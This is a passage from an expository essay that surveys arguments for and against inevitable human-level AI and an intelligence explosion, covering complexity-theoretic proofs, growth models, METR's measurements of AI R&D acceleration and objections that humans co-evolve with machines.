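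Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is what random guessing would achieve, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. This margin can be tiny, but for some fixed d it must be at least 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. For example, if there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and n = 1,000 and d = 2, the program only has to be right 50.0001% of the time. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), which can be similarly small.

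Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They reason that if the task is too hard even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

The proof works by contradiction and relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x every time, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must work out which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

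If Ingenia had a fast learning method, someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. They could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this a manageable number of times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor existed, the method would very probably find a program that beat chance, and if none existed, no program it produced could do so. The best program's score would therefore show whether a perfect predictor existed. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems such as Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia's method should not exist either.

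Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like, and that it is false to claim human-level AI is inevitable in the foreseeable future. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning.

### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the mathematics of learning arbitrary functions but denies that it applies to people. The informal description of the problem defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on at least one distribution. To rule out human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every fast method fails on the distribution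 of human behaviour.

The same proof would apply to tasks that machines have already learned. If human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the proof would imply that no computer can learn to classify them, yet computers have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is a trivial task.

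Learning succeeds in these cases because the data have structure. Natural images have a hierarchy of parts, and human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Engineers can choose a method whose built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, suit that structure, such as convolutional networks for images. The distributions known to defeat learning are quite different. One kind comes from cryptographic hash functions, which programmers design so that nobody can work back from output to input.

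A defender could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Guerzhoy answers that people's working memory is small and that they usually need pen and paper for such work. The learning problem may become easier if the data include the written steps, and if they don't, it may be hard only because the useful part has been hidden. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, for example, but that is little evidence about whether machines can match human thought.

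Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible. A later proof might take the structure of human behaviour into account, but that would require a mathematical definition of the structure, which nobody has given.

Even if the proof is sound, it would not refute all of the inevitability thesis, because Ingenia's goal is to imitate people, and a machine could surpass people without behaving like them. The systems Sutton expects, which learn from experience, would be an example.

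### Whether the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters

The theorem rests on an unproven assumption about computation. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain form can be made true by choosing true or false for each of its variables. The hypothesis stated that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

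The theorem needs a weaker assumption. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) identifies P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP as the assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The first means that some problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n) cannot be solved in polynomial time. The second means that letting the computer make random choices does not remove the difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof uses randomness, so it needs the second assumption.

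The refutation disproves neither assumption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT method as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. Enter.co makes the same distinction in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* and notes that P versus NP remains unsettled.

The refutation does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' inference from the theorem that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness, together with their assumption, shows only that the time grows faster than any polynomial. Computer scientists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to infer exponential growth from NP-hardness, and they can no longer do so. The practical change may be small, since for 1,000 variables the new formula still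 gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, ignoring constant factors. Guerzhoy's objection is much more damaging, because it would apply even if the hypothesis were true.

His 2026 paper adds an objection from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. The objection does not affect the narrow theorem, since evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour. It does count against the broader conclusion that remaking a human-level mind is infeasible. It also counts against van Rooij and colleagues' demand that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must first have a fast procedure that provably finds it, because evolution produced human minds without anyone having such a procedure.

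### Predictions from the theorem

No finite test can contradict the theorem, because it concerns how difficulty grows as n increases without limit. But van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that existing AIs fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard of barely beating chance. This is wrong, at least for written language. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text that people wrote, and they do it far better than chance.

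They also wrote that performance "cannot scale up", but scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, have risen sharply. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to account for so large a rise. The forecast about performance failed, but the exam does not measure human-likeness, since hardly any person could answer questions across so many specialities.

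Van Rooij and colleagues' claim about decoys concerns human-likeness, and the evidence for it is mixed. They predicted that rigorous testing would quickly expose an apparently human-like AI. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators did find ways to expose the models, but most interrogators did not. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Taken strictly, this rule makes the prediction impossible to refute, since a critic can always ask for another test.

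### Many abilities, no single scale

Kelly thinks that some inventions are inevitable, but not superhuman AI. In the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence is a collection of different abilities and that mice, humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also expects engineering trade-offs to make a machine that excels at some kinds of thinking worse at others.

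His argument is a problem for definitions that rely on a single scale. Chalmers's mouse comparison for AI++, for instance, requires measuring the gaps between mouse, human and machine in the same units. But people can compare two minds without such a scale if one is better at every task, since that mind is the more capable. When each is better at something, people have to decide how much each task matters before they can say which is more capable.

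The chance that one mind is better than another at everything depends on whether strong abilities tend to occur together. If ten abilities vary independently, the chance that one randomly chosen mind beats another at all ten is 1 in 1,024. In people, though, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so one person can beat another on all of them much more often than that. Engineers can also improve a machine's odds by looking for its weaknesses and working on them, unless Kelly's trade-offs stop them.

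So Kelly is right that no single scale ranks all minds, but this does not make superintelligence impossible. People could recognise a superintelligence by comparing it with the best humans on each of a list of intellectual tasks. His argument does rule out inferring general superiority from success at a few of them. The Riemann proof shows extraordinary ability in mathematics, but as Understanding AI observes, that ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle with a practical task such as planning a wedding.

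The Turing test results are uneven in the same way. GPT-4o can write working programs and translate languages, yet it did no better than a 1960s chatbot at passing for human. Some of the most accurate interrogators identified a witness as human because the witness did not know something any AI would know. To pass, a model had to hide how much more it knew than the people it was imitating.

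## Arguments that self-improvement would not run away

Many critics of the intelligence explosion still expect machines to surpass people. They dispute the next step in Good's argument, in which machines design ever better machines at increasing speed. If the critics are right, people would have years or decades to respond to each advance, instead of the months they might have in an explosion.

### Good's argument in premises

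Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument with three premises, all subject to his proviso about defeaters:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which surpasses every human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He supports the second premise by observing that engineers can usually improve a method that works. If they reach human level through machine learning, for example, they can refine the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Some methods can't be extended, such as biological reproduction, which creates human-level intelligence but does not produce geniuses when done better.

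The third premise produces the explosion. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it is also a better designer, so it can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption.

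Chalmers's argument also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, which Kelly denies exists. It requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. But then an explosion in programming ability might not spread to abilities that correlate weakly with it, such as making peace or waging war.

Yudkowsky made a separate argument about speed in 1996. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process at some point, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near that limit.

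### A simple model of growth

A single equation can represent most of these positions:

dA/dt = cAᵖ

Here A is the machines' ability, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, c sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly ability feeds back into further growth. If A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year, the results are:

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
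| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.00 | unbounded | – |

When p is ½, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 17 months. When p is 2, the doublings take a year, then six months, then three months, as in Yudkowsky's argument, and ability passes every finite value by the end of the second year. If each generation of machines takes equally long to build, the proportionality thesis alone gives p = 1. For p to exceed 1, successive generations must also take less time to build or bring proportionally larger gains in ability.

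Critics reject different values of p. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) counts exponential growth as a singularity, but *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) points out that most proponents mean something faster. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, passes a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, and becomes infinite at the end of that month.

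Walsh also objects that the shape of the curve depends on how people measure intelligence, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is a good reason not to read much into the p = 1 case. It is a weaker objection to the p = 2 case, where the quantity becomes infinite after two years, because its logarithm becomes infinite at the same time.

Bostrom's account helps explain what determines p. He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into AI by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Suppose that design effort grows as Aᵃ, because more capable machines do more of the research, and that recalcitrance grows as Aᵇ, because progress gets harder. Then p = a − b. The dispute is about whether machines add research effort faster than the research gets harder, and about other possible limits on growth,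 such as shortages of chips or energy.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in 2016 that machines would reach superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years. But he thought runaway self-improvement was improbable, partly because thinking faster is not the same as thinking better. For example, a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

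Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence are different, but replies that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. Thinking a thousand times faster would not enable a dog to play chess, but it would let a competent mathematician do a thousand years of thinking in a year. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that machines might also form more powerful mental representations than people do, which would let them think better as well as faster.

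Walsh put more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being good at improving. He observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people, not the networks, had slowly improved the learning algorithms. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but language models now help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors.

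His third objection is diminishing returns. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, a machine can improve itself forever and never do more than double its intelligence. Chalmers considers a similar series, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of only about 21%.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks the opposite more likely. He argues that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that it doesn't show that intelligence is what matters, because some of Turing's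 contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

Walsh's remaining objections concern limits. No machine can send signals faster than light or solve undecidable problems, and even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially. But people face these limits too, so the limits would stop machines from surpassing people only if they took effect near the human level. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason to assume that the limit is far above them. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit.

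*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies to each of Walsh's arguments. It reaches conclusions similar to his but gives more weight to the possibility of a singularity.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary. On this view, a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Much of human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and the environment, not the brain, currently holds people back. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve much less than Good supposed.

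Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's main piece of evidence, that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed a greater intelligence on its own. This is true, but AI researchers do not work on their own. Chollet's account suggests that civilisation does the designing. If so, the failures of isolated brains are weak evidence about whether a civilisation that includes AI can design something more intelligent. AI systems can read what people have written, use human laboratories and work together in thousands of copies. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also treat intelligence as social, yet they expect a social intelligence explosion.

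Chollet also denies that any intelligence is truly general, because every mind suits only some problems. According to *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a reply to his essay, this doesn't matter because a machine only has to outperform people in our universe, even though no mind could cope with a purely random one.

Surroundings alone cannot explain intelligence. A chimpanzee brought up in a human home has much the same environment as a child but does not learn algebra. Still, Chollet's argument gives a reason to expect delays in self-improvement. A chemist who thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for reactions to finish, and an AI researcher would still have to wait for training runs.

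### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence will then grow ever faster through many rounds of self-improvement. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the rest are harder to catch.

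One of his examples is drug research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of it, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Another example is chipmaking. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years, but they needed far more people and money to do it, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

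These cases are good evidence that progress gets harder, meaning that b in the model is above zero. They are weaker evidence about p, which also depends on a. Chip companies had to hire and train every additional researcher. If AI did the research, better AI would increase the supply of researchers. Effort could then grow faster than difficulty, even though Thorstad is right that machines do not make the problems any easier.

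Bottlenecks could also limit self-improvement. If a computer program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, speeding up the rest can make it at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI research to have such steps, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. This argument is strong against growth that takes hours or days but weaker against growth that takes years, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into one year.

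Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. Researchers have found this in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But in chess and Go, the rating scale partly explains the result. Both games use the Elo system, in which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds.

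His warning about extending trends is harder to answer. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Rapid growth in AI could slow in the same way.

### AI research at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of whether AI is speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

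The main evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests and includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause because it had not grown faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

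The estimate depends on how analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative methods, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

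Individual employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates are accurate, the work that AI doesn't speed up could explain why the company-wide gain is smaller. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. To go much further, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work.

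METR (2026) had faced the same problem in July, when it tried to explain an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers moving time from coding to other kinds of work because more code was of limited use without them. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, but additional code was very valuable. METR could not tell from the total amount of code which explanation was true.

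Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies choosing which goals to pursue as part of the remaining work. Claude is still much worse at this, although it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the following twelve months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

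A doubling of speed shows that AI can contribute to its own improvement, but not that p is greater than 1. A useful new tool can raise the pace just once, which in the model is an increase in c. Evidence of a runaway would be a speed-up that kept growing as the AI models improved. Still, some well-informed people had expected less than a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

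### How fast task length is doubling

METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using the method in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Researchers record how long each task takes a skilled person, test a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

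METR first found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the doubling time for more recent models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to supply a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and time horizons are a good candidate.

Time horizons have limits as a measure of general ability. Most of the tasks involve software, and few have been long. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A task that takes a person twice as long is also not necessarily twice as hard.

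A p above 1 would shorten the doubling time, but so could a single change of method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found acceleration on three of four measures. Two straight lines best explained those three, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On that explanation, progress shifted from one steady trend to a faster one rather than speeding up continually. However, several accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

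### Google DeepMind's figures

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company surveyed twelve senior managers and specialists and tracked an index built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

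After 1 April the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so Google could not rule out chance, but a few months of data may be too little to detect a real change of that size. The result is compatible with a modest speed-up, including one near the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

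Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, credited recursive self-improvement with faster development and better models. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping to develop later ones, under human oversight. Both men could be right, since AI can help to build its successors long before it can build them alone. Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that this help had become more important since October, but a measured trend would be stronger evidence.

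### Passing people without a runaway

Machines could still surpass people even if their growth were slow. Suppose A = 1 is the ability of the best human researchers. With p at ½, machines would reach twelve times that level in ten years and a hundred times in 36, though each doubling would take longer than the one before. If c were ten times smaller, the same growth would take ten times as long. To show that machines will never surpass people, a critic of the explosion would need to establish a ceiling at or below human ability, and neither Walsh nor Thorstad argues for one that low.

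Walsh thought people might have to program much of a superhuman machine "painfully" themselves. They could then stop at any stage, which they might be unable to do once machines were improving themselves. But if they kept going and their own abilities stayed the same, machines would eventually overtake them.

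## The objection that people are assumed to stand still

Other critics reject the assumption that people's abilities stay the same. Forecasters who predict that machines will surpass people usually compare future machines with today's people. Good expected an intelligence explosion to leave human intelligence far behind, and Chalmers defined AI++ by its distance from the most intelligent human. Both compared improving machines with a fixed human standard. METR's time horizons have a similar limit because they depend on how long a skilled person took to complete each task when the researchers timed it.

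The critics reply that as machines improve, the people who live beside them will also have better tools, know more and organise themselves differently. This is hard to dispute, but the stronger claim that these changes will keep machines from ever surpassing people needs further argument.

### Machines as limbs

Butler was the first to raise the objection, and he raised it against his own article. In July 1865, two years after publishing "Darwin among the Machines", the same Christchurch newspaper printed his *Lucubratio Ebria* (roughly, "drunken late-night thoughts"). In it he called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". He attributed this view to an earlier correspondent of the paper and did not mention that he was that correspondent.

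Butler now argued that machines are additional human limbs. Other animals' limbs change only by natural selection, unplanned and over millions of years, but people can add a limb on purpose. He imagined an ape that carried a stick, learned to walk upright with its help, and later used it as a weapon and a lever. The mind grew because there was more to handle. Bees have a high civilisation but cannot add to their bodies, so to human eyes they stay the same from century to century. A human, by contrast, is "a shifting basis on which no equilibrium of habit and civilisation can be established". If Butler is right, every better machine is an improvement in people, so it makes little sense to ask whether machines will surpass them.

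The philosopher Andy Clark similarly writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine brains with non-biological resources. Butler had already given the example of a man who keeps his memory in a pocket-book.

The comparison works for umbrellas, notebooks and trains, which do nothing until someone uses them, but less well for an AI agent that plans and acts for hours without instructions. Calling such an agent a limb assumes that a person controls it, which proponents of the takeover thesis deny.

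Butler also made the mistake he criticised. He wrote that the Chinese had stopped inventing and that their civilisation had become as fixed as that of the ants, which proved badly wrong as a forecast of the next 160 years.

### Partners for an interim

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to be more than extensions of the human body. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the relationship he wanted to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. He contrasted this with automated systems in which people only do what engineers have failed to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

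His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. Once he took several hours to make the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed that he often chose what to study based on how much clerical work it involved.

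Licklider admitted that this is a sample of one, but it suggests how much a computer could help and where the help would stop. Even if computers did the clerical 85% instantly, the other 15% would limit him to working 6.7 times as fast. To go faster, he would have to let the computer do some of the thinking.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected people to play an active part until then, in partnership with computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought these years should be the most creative in human history.

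Vinge thought people might use machines to become superhumanly intelligent themselves. He called this intelligence amplification and expected it to be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed decision software that people could guide as well as consult, and networks that would let a group work almost as a single organism.

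He had hoped to find a clearly safer route to the singularity but concluded that he had not. Amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite". Humans have also inherited a tendency to treat competition as deadly, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might be kinder.

### Growth that belongs to a civilisation

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the objection to whole societies in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply by another writer, Chiang argued that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. His example was the Manhattan Project, which he thought had needed the combined populations of the United States and Europe.

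This is close to Chollet's argument that civilisation stores much of human intelligence, but Chiang says more about how people get cleverer by inventing and sharing tools for thinking. In *The Next Cognitive Revolution*, a short essay for the tyre company Pirelli, he gives writing as the main example. People write out speeches that nobody will read, because writing helps them organise their ideas. He expects software to become another such tool, and thinks people will not appreciate it until they are fluent in it. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had similar hopes in the 1960s.

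In a lecture reported in *A possible future for expanding cognition* (Jankovic, 2024), Chiang also contrasted literacy with a smartphone, saying that literacy "cannot easily be taken away". People who learn to read have an ability of their own, whereas people who get answers from a company's AI model lose that help if the company withdraws it. The objection is much stronger if AI gives people abilities they keep, which is a question for studies of learning and deskilling.

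*Until Its Time Comes* accepts most of Chiang's reasoning but replies that AI is part of civilisation. The same reply applies to Chollet's argument.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from a history much like Chiang's. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. In their account, each advance came from a new way of combining minds, so they expect the next one to come from mixed groups of people and AI agents, which they call centaurs. They think the idea of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

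Their history is less reassuring about the people in these groups. They describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy, and they consider the system more intelligent than he was. Someone can evidently belong to a cleverer society without becoming cleverer or more powerful. Evans and colleagues also expect most of the new minds to be non-biological, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. One trillion agents would be 125 for every person.

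They also found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by simulating a debate among several points of view. Intelligence may well depend on social interaction, but machines can apparently simulate some of that interaction themselves.

### Time to adapt

The objection can also be about experience instead of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) made this case in an essay on common mistakes in predicting AI. He compared many forecasts to Hollywood films in which the world is the same as today except for one new thing. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost perfectly human robot from a pay phone.

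Brooks thinks people who fear a hostile superintelligence are making the same mistake. Long before anyone could build one, there would be less intelligent hostile machines, and before those, grumpy and annoying ones. People would have plenty of experience with them by then, and would have adjusted both the machines and the world around them.

This requires time, but it doesn't require people to become more intelligent. Brooks expected people to have plenty of time. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but by 2026 AI was writing most of Google's production code.

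His forecasts about hardware have held up better. Engineers in Munich demonstrated a self-driving van on a public motorway in 1987, and Brooks guessed that real deployment might come four to six decades later. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver and request guidance from a remote specialist when the road ahead is ambiguous. Reaching this point took a little under four decades. People may therefore have decades to adapt where change depends on vehicles and factories, but only a few years where it depends on software. Even years of experience with annoying machines will not help much if more capable machines fail in new ways.

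The philosopher Yuk Hui thinks the trouble is a lack of imagination. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), Hui observes that the technology industry keeps announcing the end of one job after another "while the social structure and our social imaginary remain unchanged". The social imaginary is the way people picture their life together. People welcomed horses and steam engines because these relieved them of hard labour. Hui thinks they fear AI because they still imagine themselves at the centre of production, organising information, a role machines have already taken over.

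He wants people to treat machines as prostheses that help their users realise their potential, but he does not predict that people will do so. He fears that the industry's talk of replacement will help bring it about. Because his version of the objection is a proposal, it is difficult to test, but it bears directly on inevitability because it makes human development depend partly on what people decide to want.

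### A model of people who learn from machines

A simple model shows how much the objection can achieve. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. Let M be the ability of machines and H the ability of people. Machines improve exponentially at a rate r, and people learn from them at a rate k times the gap:

dM/dt = rM

dH/dt = k(M − H)

The further ahead machines get, the more there is for people to learn from them, and the faster people improve. Economists have long applied the same idea to technology, following *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966). A country far behind the best technology has more to copy, and better education helps it catch up faster.

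Let x be the ratio H/M. The two equations then combine into one:

dx/dt = k − (k + r)x

The ratio stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at x = k/(k + r). Wherever x starts, it moves towards this value. If k is 0.25 a year and r is 1 a year, the ratio settles at 0.25/1.25, or one fifth.

Suppose that machines have just drawn level with people and that both abilities equal 1. The model then gives these results:

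| Years | Machines | People | Gap | People as a share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 43% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 22% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 29.9 | 118.5 | 20% |

People never stop developing. After five years they are thirty times as able as when they started, and in percentage terms they are improving almost as fast as the machines. But the machines surpass them immediately, and the absolute gap keeps growing.

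So the objection is right that the static view gives a false picture. If people had stayed at 1, they would have had less than 1% of the machines' ability after five years, instead of 20%. But faster learning narrows the gap without closing it. People stay at half the machines' level only if k equals r, and at 90% only if k is nine times r.

People in this model also cannot get ahead, because they grow only by learning what machines can already do. If they improve on their own as well, at a rate g smaller than r, the ratio settles at k/(k + r − g). With g at 0.5, the ratio rises from a fifth to a third. People draw level only if they improve on their own as fast as the machines do.

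The result also depends on how fast machines improve, which is the subject of the dispute about runaway growth. If r were 0.05, so that machines improved by about 5% a year, people would settle at 83% of the machines' level. If machines stopped improving, people would gradually catch up with them. In a runaway, where growth is faster than exponential, people would keep learning, but their level as a share of the machines' would fall towards zero.

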